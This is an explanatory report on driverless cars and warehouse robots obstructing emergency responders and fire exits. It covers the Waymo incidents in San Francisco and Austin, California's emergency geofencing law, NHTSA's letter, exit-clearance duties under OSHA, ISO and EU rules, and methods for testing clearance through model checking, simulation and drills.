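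In a blackout, each of the 800 cars sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet would send 80 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 40. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. Each car then gets an answer once every 20 minutes, driving for 10 of those minutes and standing still for the other 10.

| Cars in the fleet | Average stop per request | Cars standing still at any moment |
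|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 30 seconds | About 10 |
| 800 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 1,600 | 30 minutes | 1,200 |

With 20 employees, at most 400 cars can drive at once, and every car beyond that adds to the number standing still. A test with 200 cars would not have revealed this limit, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that the checks had worked before.

The company could hire more staff, have its cars send fewer requests, or have them wait somewhere harmless. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It announced software updates that give the cars information about regional power failures, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the invented fleet, if each of the 800 cars sent one request per 30 minutes of driving, the total would fall to about 27 a minute, well within what the staff can handle. However, the cars would cross more dark junctions without a person confirming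 the decision.

Waymo also changed how it uses its staff. At the March hearing, its representatives apologized and described more training for emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. SFCTA reports that they declined to disclose how many remote operators the company has per car, when it would increase its capacity, or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had too few staff for its fleet or no reasonable number would have been enough.

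The surge also delayed answers on the hotline for police and firefighters, so the line was slowest when they most needed it. Separate staff for the hotline would prevent this, but they would be idle on most days. Senator Edward Markey looked into remote assistance across the industry and wrote to the federal regulator that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote operators vary widely (Markey, 2026).

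Where a car waits matters as much as how long it waits. A car that pulls over to the kerb before it sends a request can wait half an hour without blocking an ambulance. Late in the blackout, Waymo suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Indoor fleets need this kind of clearance after a fire alarm, but Waymo ordered it only after its cars had blocked the streets.

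The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a company that applies to run a driverless service to describe how its cars come to a safe stop after a dangerous failure, including how they move away from traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". In gridlock this may not be practicable, because a car surrounded by stopped cars can't reach the kerb, so it would have to pull over while there is still room.

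### The ambulance in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire near a beer garden on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured. The Austin Chronicle reports that the first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. Ambulance service commander Roger Patterson said that about eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of a responding ambulance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a video that showed it blocking the street for about a minute. The ambulance took another route, and city officials said the delay did not affect patient care.

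A longer obstruction followed a few minutes later. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but found four or five Waymo cars lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances behind them. For several minutes, police officers and firefighters tried to direct the cars south with hand signals. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff.

Waymo confirmed that the car on Nueces Street was on its way to pick up a passenger near the shooting, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). This explains why the car was in the area, but not why it stopped. It may have stopped because its software detected the ambulance and had no rule for getting out of the way on a narrow street. It may also have been waiting for a remote employee, as in San Francisco, or looking for a place to pick up its passenger.

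Records of the car's planned route and its messages to remote staff would probably settle the question. Waymo told The Austin Chronicle that it had given officials a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event. The company did not attend the city's public meeting about the event in April.

The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe stayed there through several cycles of the traffic light, so a red light alone doesn't explain why they didn't move. Austin police lieutenant William White told the meeting that driverless cars follow traffic signals more reliably than officers' directions, and that his department had noticed this since July 2023. Most likely, the cars could not interpret the hand signals and had no safe default that would get them out of the junction.

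Driverless cars had obstructed crews in Austin before. In October 2025 a Waymo entered the scene of a fire, reversed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. The first mistake was entering the scene, so a better rule for where to stop would not have been enough. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes the March blockage as the latest of several problems with driverless cars in the city, including blocking traffic and illegally passing school buses. The city has logged 248 reports since 2023, but these include collisions and near misses, and nobody has independently verified them.

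### Stopping in front of fire stations

WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* describes a recording of a meeting between San Francisco officials and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The officials complained that Waymo cars were "frequently now blocking our fire stations from access". Carroll told the regulator that the cars were "backsliding" on things that had improved.

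A car that stops at a fire station to pick up a passenger is a different problem from a car stranded at a dark traffic light, because the location is predictable. A fire station stays in the same place for decades, and the company can mark its driveway on the map. If the software still chooses that spot because it is the closest free space to the passenger, the choice saves the passenger a short walk at the risk of blocking a fire engine. A route planner makes the same mistake indoors when it treats an exit zone as ordinary floor or protects it only with a soft penalty.

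The remedy would be a hard constraint against stopping in front of any fire station. Cars could still drive past, and passengers would walk a little further. The constraint would cost the company little, since a city has few fire stations.

However, it is unclear from the public account how many of these stops were pick-ups. Some cars may have stopped there because they detected a fire engine coming out with its lights flashing, and a hard constraint on pick-ups wouldn't prevent those stops. It is also unclear from the complaint why the problem came back. A software update could have removed an earlier restriction, or a larger fleet could be making more stops everywhere.

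Waymo cars also block oncoming fire engines. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described engines "nose to nose" with a car that detects the siren but then stops. Stopping for a siren is often sensible, but not in the lane the fire engine needs. The department has 31 internal reports on incidents with driverless cars. Crews can report a blockage by scanning a code on the car, but Elias said this works only some of the time.

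In 2023, when Waymo shared the streets with its competitor Cruise, the fire department had already logged about 50 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with emergency crews or obstructed fire stations, according to *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023). The newer total of 31 doesn't show a decline, because it has no stated period and may count only the cases in which an officer wrote a formal report. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, says that things have improved over the last couple of years, but the emergency officials who spoke to NHTSA said the opposite.

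### A no-go area that emergency services can set

If a car's software can't recognize an emergency, someone at the scene can tell the company where the emergency is. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code has given emergency officials the legal power to send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which directs its cars to leave or avoid an area. A geofence is a boundary drawn on a digital map.

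The statute on FindLaw gives this power to an "emergency response official", which includes dispatchers, police officers and other first responders. The emergency must be sudden and unexpected, and require immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

A message reaches the cars in several steps:

1. The official identifies the place by an address, a junction, coordinates or any other customary description, and sets how long the cars must stay away.
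2. The message goes to the company by any commonly available means of communication, not directly to the cars.
3. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The cars stay away for the time the official has set. The official can extend it if the emergency lasts longer.

A company has 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages, so a fire department that hasn't arranged this in advance may be unable to use the system when a fire breaks out.

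An official who gains nothing from completed trips can now order an area closed. Indoor safety layers need the same separation of authority. But the company still carries out closure orders, so the official depends on its staff, software and radio links, some of which may be overloaded in the same emergency.

### What cars already inside must do

Cars already in the area must leave it, but the statute sets no deadline for leaving. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a company that sends the instruction after 110 seconds has met the limit even if a car then takes ten minutes to leave. The summary in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* could give the impression that cars must be gone within two minutes. The statute also doesn't specify a route out or what should happen to passengers on board.

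An earlier DMV draft used stronger wording, defining an "avoidance area" as a place where driverless operation was prohibited (California DMV, 2026). Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. The department agreed and changed the definition to refer to the company's duty to issue the direction, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The final definition weakens the rule because a company can point to the time it sent the instruction, whereas under the earlier definition a car found inside the area after the order would itself have been evidence of a violation. The softer wording has a practical reason, since a car on a blocked street can't leave the moment an area closes. The department could instead have set a time limit for leaving, with an exception for cars that had no way out.

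The DMV has nevertheless warned that it may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate a geofence. It can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, and can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. It is unclear how the DMV would treat a company that sent its instruction on time but whose cars did not move.

Officials have other ways to deal with a single car that is in the way. The company must answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and each car must have a device that lets a responder beside it reach remote staff just as quickly. If the 30-second limit had been in force and met during the San Francisco blackout, a caller would not have spent an hour on hold. Remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. If the car has an override system, police and firefighters must get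 access to it and training in how to use it.

Waymo says that emergency crews asked for a way to move its cars, and that it doesn't want crews moving them to become the default. San Francisco officials agree that it shouldn't, because moving a taxi takes a firefighter away from the fire.

### Have the directives worked?

There appear to be no public figures on how many geofencing messages California officials have sent since July, how quickly companies responded or how long cars took to leave. The best available evidence comes from Austin, where the California law doesn't apply. City staff there expect companies to close off the area within about 1,000 feet (305 metres) of a major emergency. On the night of the shooting this didn't happen quickly, and Patterson said the area was "significantly smaller" than expected.

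The circle's size matters because halving the radius leaves only a quarter of the streets covered, and ambulances may approach on some of the streets left out. The Austin case is evidence that an informal expectation isn't enough, but it gives little indication of whether a legal duty with a time limit would work better.

The times in Austin give an idea of what California's limit could achieve. A car driving at 25 miles per hour needs about 27 seconds to get from the centre of a circle with a 1,000-foot radius to its edge, or perhaps a minute in traffic. If a dispatcher had sent a message five minutes after the first call, the company would have had until the seventh minute to instruct its cars, and they would have been out by the eighth, about when the Waymo stopped in front of the ambulance. A dispatcher who waited for the first police report from the scene could easily have been too late.

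A quicker response is possible without changing the law. The company's software could pass on a valid message within seconds instead of taking the full two minutes. A dispatch centre could also send a message automatically for certain calls, such as a shooting. False alarms would then close streets to robotaxis unnecessarily, but that is much less harmful than blocking an ambulance.

Geofencing works best on cars that are still outside the area and able to drive, and it does little for a car that is already stuck. During the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, days after the law took effect, several Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks, so no message could have moved them. In a citywide blackout, officials would have to close a third of the city, and cars trying to leave would join the traffic jam. An order to pull over at the nearest safe place would be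 more useful, but the statute provides only for messages to leave or avoid an area.

### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

On 8 July, a week after the California law took effect, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars across the country about "a clear pattern" of these cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

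The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use the term when a system works as intended but its design isn't good enough for the situations it meets, so the companies can't dismiss such a case as a broken part or a rare software fault. Morrison also rejected the argument that emergency scenes are exceptional "edge cases".

The letter sets no technical requirements or deadline for a fix. In it, the agency calls on developers to put resources into the problem, announces meetings by the end of the month and warns that it will use its enforcement powers against companies that don't address significant safety concerns. Carrier Management (2026) points out that the letter doesn't name any companies or specific incidents. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the pattern includes the cases in San Francisco and Austin, or how often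 each kind of failure occurred.

The agency doesn't appear to have published what came out of the meetings. In *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, its press release about the letter, NHTSA says it has begun two longer projects, developing national performance standards for driverless cars and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. A performance standard could require a car to recognize a fire scene or respond to an officer's hand signals in a repeatable test. Until such a standard exists, the agency has to argue each case from its general powers over unsafe vehicles.

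### Penalties and state rules

California also has a law, Senate Bill 1246, that penalizes companies directly. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the penalties start in July 2028 and apply when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

Thirty minutes is a long threshold for an emergency. City & County of San Francisco officials noted in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that a fire can double in size in one minute. The Waymo on Nueces Street blocked the ambulance for about a minute, and the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe failed to follow hand signals for several minutes, so neither incident would come close to the threshold. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco probably would meet it, if a single car caused the whole delay.

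With a half-hour threshold, a company can hardly claim that it had no time to react, and the penalty gives it a reason to keep enough staff and tow trucks available. But the penalty gives it no reason to cut a ten-minute blockage to one minute. The city would also need its own records of when each blockage begins and ends, because Cruise did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted in 2023, and Waymo declined to give the same information about the blackout.

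San Francisco may go further than the state. Supervisor Connie Chan is working on a fee that would recover the city's costs whenever a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. The city attorney was still drafting it in July 2026. The fee could cover short blockages too, though it may be small. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says that a ticket for several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", but he sees some validity in the argument that keeping a tally of tickets is enough to change its behaviour. That record may matter more than the money to a company that needs a permit to operate.

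A 2017 Texas law prevents cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, so Austin could not require the geofence it expected. In 2025, Senate Bill 2807 created a statewide authorization, which the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or revoke. New regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An emergency response plan could include a geofence with a fixed radius and time limit. A plan that only describes whom to call would leave officers in much the same position as on the night of the shooting.

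In 2023, Mullin and Nancy Pelosi asked NHTSA to collect more detailed data on how driverless cars operate. Congress is now considering the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would set national safety standards and require companies to report more data. Parts of the bill could also limit what states and cities may regulate. If those limits covered emergency geofencing, California officials could lose the geofencing power they gained in July.

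## Who must keep exits clear and how it is tested

Employers must keep workplace exits clear, even when a robot blocks one because of a fault in another company's software. The companies that supply the robots and software also have legal duties, but these concern machine safety and do not set a time limit for clearing an exit.

### One blocked exit, four companies

Suppose a fire alarm goes off in a warehouse while a loaded robot is standing in front of a fire door, and the robot stays there for six minutes. The occupier, a logistics company, put in the door last spring and never added it to the robots' map. The integrator, which installed the system and connected it to the alarm panel, tested the alarm with three robots, but the fleet now has forty. The supplier of the fleet manager wrote a route planner that lets robots wait on any unmarked floor. The robot maker designed its robots to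 stand still after losing their network connection, and this one had lost its connection.

Any of the four companies could have prevented or shortened the blockage, but the occupier, as the workers' employer, must keep the door clear. The American rule is section 1910.37 of the federal workplace safety regulations, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes*, requires exit routes to be "free and unobstructed" and bans materials and equipment from them, even temporarily. The coverage rule in eCFR is "Every employer is covered", and section 1910.37 has no exception for equipment that moves by itself.

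The rule bans equipment "placed" in an exit route, which includes the way to the door as well as the floor in front of it. A robot that stands at the door for six minutes obstructs the route however the rule is read, but it is unclear whether a robot that drives through in three seconds has been "placed" there. If it has, the rule could keep robots out of every aisle that people use to leave.

The same section requires safeguards such as sprinklers, alarms and fire doors to be in working order at all times. If an employer relies on an automatic clearance system to keep an exit usable, an inspector could reasonably treat that system as one of these safeguards.

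In the European Union, Directive 89/654/EEC on workplaces also requires employers to keep emergency exits and the routes to them clear at all times. Member states apply it through their own laws.

Some occupiers turn the duty to keep exits clear into a rule for robots. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires steps to ensure that mobile service robots don't stop in front of emergency exits, fire alarms or fire extinguishers. It also requires a user to escort any robot without a defined travel path or keep it in direct view. This supervision would prevent most blocked exits, but a warehouse with forty robots can't assign a person to each one.

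### What ISO 3691-4 asks of the floor

ISO 3691-4 (*Industrial trucks*, 2023) is the main international safety standard for driverless warehouse vehicles. It covers autonomous mobile robots and older types of automated vehicle, but not vehicles built before it was published. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

According to the standard, whether a robot can work safely depends strongly on the condition of its operating zone, the defined area where it works. An annex sets out how to prepare this zone, and anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. Places where a person could be exposed to a hazard, such as load transfer areas and spots with little clearance, count as operating hazard zones. The standard also distinguishes restricted zones, enclosed to keep out unauthorized people, from confined zones, enclosed to keep out everyone.

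These categories mainly protect people from the robots. The standard defines an escape route as space for a person "to exit away from the hazard(s)", which could be a gap that lets a worker step out of a robot's path. A floor can have many such gaps even when a parked robot is blocking the fire door.

ISO counts traffic control as part of a driverless truck system, so the standard at least partly covers the fleet manager. But the headings of its safety requirements cover things such as brakes, steering, stability and the detection of people, not route planning or the evacuation of a building. One heading mentions an emergency exit, but it comes just before the one on the driving position, so it most likely refers to getting out of the vehicle.

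The standard also does not cover the additional hazards of robots meant for public zones, where people have not been trained or instructed about the robots. A library or a hospital corridor with visitors would normally be such a zone. For these sites, ISO points to ISO 13482 instead. A robot that meets ISO 3691-4 in a warehouse may therefore need a new assessment before it delivers meals on a ward.

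### What the EU Machinery Regulation adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It governs how companies design and supply machines, and leaves the protection of workers who use them partly to the member states. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment for machinery.

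One requirement comes close to covering exits. An autonomous mobile machine's movement must take into account the risks of the area where it is meant to move and work. A fire door is part of that area, so a risk assessment that ignores it would be hard to defend. However, the requirement sets no deadline for clearing the door and no limit on how long a robot may stand there.

Another requirement applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which could include a planner that keeps learning while in use. The control system must not let such a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. If the manufacturer leaves the exit zones out of that space, a robot that drives into one breaks the requirement. No equivalent rule applies to ordinary search-based planners.

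The regulation also requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks and, where necessary, trigger "certain safeguard movements" or allow someone to trigger them. A designer could argue that driving out of a doorway is such a movement, but would still have to show that moving the robot, which may weigh a tonne, among people is safer than stopping it.

Responsibility depends on who counts as the manufacturer. Machines arranged and controlled to work "as an integral whole" can count as one machine. Whether separate vehicles under one fleet manager meet that definition is debatable. If they do, the forty robots and their fleet manager need one manufacturer for the whole system. This is usually the integrator, but an occupier that assembles the system for its own use could be the manufacturer.

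An occupier can also become the manufacturer of the overall system later. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, advises that this happens if an end user adds a new type of machine and a risk analysis finds new or greater hazards.

The regulation defines "substantial modification" more narrowly. The original manufacturer must not have planned for the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Expanding a fleet from 175 robots to 300 of the same type would probably not qualify, even though it increases the risk of blocked exits.

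### VDA 5050 zones are not safety functions

VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) defines VDA 5050, the common interface between fleet managers and robots. Although the interface has zones that look like protection for exits, the document states that it should not be regarded or applied as a safety standard. It also does not divide responsibility among operators, integrators, vehicle makers and suppliers of fleet control. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which leads the interface's development, explains in *What is the VDA 5050?* that the robots must separately comply with local safety standards.

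Under the rules for "BLOCKED" zones, a robot must not enter such a zone, and a robot already inside one must stop and report a critical error. This works for a permanent exit zone that is empty when the rule takes effect. But if an operator blocks the area around a fire door after the alarm, a robot already at the door has to stay there until it receives a new order.

A "RELEASE" zone is better for an exit that robots have to pass. A robot needs permission to enter and stays out if no answer arrives in time. The fleet manager can give the permission an expiry time. The operator can choose "STOP", "CONTINUE" or "EVACUATE" for a robot that is still inside when the permission expires. If nobody chooses, the robot stops.

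If a site uses "EVACUATE" with permissions that last ten seconds, a robot that loses its connection in the exit zone would try to leave by itself once its permission ran out. The robot maker decides how the robot leaves and where it goes, so the site has to test this on each model.

The fleet manager sends orders, zones and permissions in a "best effort" mode, which does not guarantee delivery. A robot that loses its connection continues its order up to the last point the fleet manager has released. At 1 metre per second with 12 metres of released path left, it would drive for another 12 seconds after an alarm it did not receive. If the released path ends in front of a fire door, the robot stops there. An independent safety layer could stop it earlier, but not necessarily in a better place.

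### Where the planner is left uncovered

In the warehouse with the blocked door, the three suppliers might have met every rule for machines while the occupier broke the rule on keeping exits clear.

| Company | What it controls | Main duty | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupier | Building, number of robots, daily use | Keep exit routes clear | How to check a planner it didn't write |
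| Integrator | Map, alarm connection, refuge bays | Safety of the whole system, if it is the manufacturer | How quickly the robots must clear an exit |
| Robot maker | Brakes, scanner, response to a lost connection | Safety of each robot | Where the fleet manager sends the robots |
| Supplier of the fleet manager | Routes and waiting places | Mostly what its contract requires | Whether the planner must protect exits at all |

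The Machinery Regulation covers software sold separately as a safety component, but a planner is unlikely to qualify. A safety component must perform a safety function, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The planner exists to get deliveries done, and the fleet can't work without it. Software that only clears exits after an alarm fits the definition much better, since the robots can deliver without it and its failure could endanger people. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe clearance as a convenience. Magazino calls its fire alarm mode a "safety feature", but also "a convenient way to stop all operations".

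Robot makers pass part of the job of keeping exits clear to their customers. MiR advises customers to cover the risk of "failure or stoppage in front of emergency exits" in their own contingency plans. This is sensible because MiR can't know where a customer's fire doors are. A contingency plan can ensure that someone notices a stopped robot and knows how to move it, but it can't keep a battery from dying in front of a door.

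The occupier can close much of the gap by contract. The contract should name the person who keeps the list of exit zones, set a time limit for clearing them, require the supplier to give notice before updating the planner, and give the occupier access to the robots' position records. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable some safety records, such as a five-year log of safety software versions, but only so that authorities can check compliance. That provision gives an occupier investigating a blocked door no right to those records.

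### Checking a model of the planner

A planner can pass thousands of ordinary test runs and still fail in a rare combination of events. Engineers can search for such combinations with model checking. They write a simplified model of the floor, the robots and the planner's rules, and a program checks every state the model can reach.

In the nine-cell grid, the exit is at B1 and a shelf now fills B2, so a robot at the exit can leave only through A1 or C1. Three robots normally drive past the exit from A1 to C1, but can reverse after an alarm. They can occupy the eight free cells in 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements. Each robot may be working or not, and the alarm may be on or off, which gives 336 × 8 × 2 = 5,376 combinations.

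The engineer then states the requirement precisely. After an alarm, B1 must be empty within three steps and stay empty:

G(alarm → F≤3 G empty(B1))

G means "at every step from now on" and F≤3 means "at some point within three steps". The engineer excludes breakdowns in B1 itself, because a planner cannot move a robot that has broken down.

A sensible clearance rule passes the test when at most one robot has failed, because if one neighbour of the robot at the exit has failed, the other can move aside and let it out. With two failures, the program finds a counterexample. Robot a follows b past the exit, b breaks down in C1, and c, which is in A1 close behind a, loses its connection and stops. Robot a still works but can't get out of B1.

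The engineer can add a rule that robot c must wait in A2 until robot a has left the exit zone. Robot a can then back out into A1, and the model passes even with two failures. The rule reduces throughput somewhat, but the engineer knows which failure it prevents.

This doesn't work for a whole warehouse. In the small warehouse that Luo and colleagues studied, 300 interchangeable robots can stand in about 10²⁵⁵ arrangements on the 948 open cells. Engineers can instead model one exit with its aisle and nearest bays, or check the safety layer, which has far simpler rules than the planner. In either case the proof covers only the model, so a model without pallets can't show what happens when someone leaves one in A1.

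### Simulation with injected faults

Simulation can test the actual fleet manager on a full-size floor. The software sends its usual commands to simulated robots while the tester sets off alarms and adds faults.

| Injected fault | How to simulate it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Lost network | Cut one robot's connection just before the alarm and let it finish its released path | Where it stops and which robots it blocks |
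| Dead robot | Stop a robot in the aisle that leads to the refuge bays | How many robots behind it can't get out |
| Unfinished task | Start the alarm just after a robot has begun to handle a load | When the last robot leaves the escape route |

Each simulated fault should match how the site's robots behave. For Magazino's robots, the simulation has to include the time a robot takes to finish its current handling task and the several minutes before a disconnected robot enters fire alarm mode. Simulating an immediate response would make the results look too good.

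Faults also need to be tested in pairs, because the counterexample on the grid required two faults. With three kinds of fault, there are seven cases: no fault, each fault alone and each pair. If the exit stays blocked in one alarm out of 1,000, a test of 1,000 random alarms has a 37% chance of missing the problem, and a test of 3,000 has a 5% chance. Simulating 3,000 alarms for each of the seven cases makes 21,000 in total, which a computer can run overnight if each takes about two seconds.

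Triggering alarms at random times gives an estimate of the failure rate, but it wastes many runs on moments when every robot is far from an exit. The tester should also trigger alarms at the worst moments, such as when a queue reaches the exit zone, and report those results separately. Combining the two sets of results would make the overall failure rate look higher than it is.

### Live drills and what to log

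A live drill tests what the simulator leaves out, such as a broken cable between the alarm panel and the fleet manager. It should start at the panel rather than at the fleet manager's screen. The robots should carry normal loads, and the first drills should be run with nobody in their way.

A drill is most useful at the busiest hour, when stopping the robots also loses the most trips. In the forty-robot warehouse, a ten-minute stop loses about 100 trips. A manager may prefer to hold the drill on Sunday morning, when the aisles are nearly empty, but it is least likely to find a problem then.

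Between drills, the site can log how well the exits stay clear.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Exit-zone occupancy | Seconds per hour for each exit, with crossing, waiting and broken-down robots counted separately |
| Longest stay | The longest time one robot spent in the zone that day |
| Time from alarm to clear | From the panel's signal until the last robot and its load have left the escape route |
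| Robots that didn't respond | Every robot that failed to confirm the alarm or reach a safe place |

If robots cross an exit zone 60 times an hour and each crossing takes 3 seconds, they occupy the zone for 180 seconds an hour. If that time rises to 400 seconds without more crossings, robots have probably started to wait there. For each exit, the site should record the slowest time to clear after an alarm, not the average. If an exit never clears, the site should record the drill as a failure.

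The data must be detailed enough to show a crossing. Under VDA 5050, a robot reports its state when certain events occur and otherwise at least every 30 seconds, so a 3-second visit could fall between two reports. An optional channel in the interface sends positions much more often. A "RELEASE" zone also helps, because the robot sends a new report when it leaves the zone and removes its request.

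### What a few drills prove

Suppose a fleet fails to clear the exits in a share p of all alarms. If the drills are independent, the chance that n drills in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that n passes leave open at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A fleet that failed in 45% of alarms would still pass five drills in a row about one time in twenty. The library trial in Tampines planned five alarm runs, so even five passes would not have ruled out a failure rate that high.

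| Drills, all passed | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 drills without a failure, which is almost 25 years at one drill a month. A site that plans in advance to allow for one failure needs 473 drills. Deciding to allow for a failure after it happens, or drilling until the numbers look good, weakens the result.

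Five drills are still worth doing. If a fault blocks the exit in half of all alarms, five drills have a 97% chance of revealing it. A disconnected alarm cable would show up in the first drill.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume each drill is an independent sample of real alarms. Suppose the fleet always clears the exits in quiet hours and always fails in the busiest quarter of the working day. If alarms come at random times during the working day, the true failure rate is 25%. A site that drills only in quiet hours would pass all 299 drills and conclude that the failure rate is below 1%.

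Repeating a drill on the same day adds little if the robots, loads and traffic stay the same. A site could run 30 drills on each of ten Sundays and record 300 passes. If drills on the same day always have the same result, the site has only ten independent results, which are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. After a software update, passes with the old planner may also be weak evidence about the new one. Running 300 drills at one a month would take 25 years, and the site would probably replace the planner and the robots several times in that period.

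Engineers can run hundreds of alarms in simulation, but 299 simulated alarms without a failure show only that the simulated failure rate is below 1%. Live drills should check whether the simulator matches the real robots. If it predicts that an exit will clear in 14 seconds and the robots take 22, the engineers have to correct the simulator and repeat the simulated alarms.

With only four drills a year, a site will learn more by choosing difficult conditions than by picking times at random. It could hold one in the busiest hour, one with a switched-off robot in the aisle to the bays, one with a wireless access point disconnected, and one just as robots are lifting heavy loads. These drills are more likely to find a fault before a real emergency, though they don't give a failure rate for ordinary alarms.
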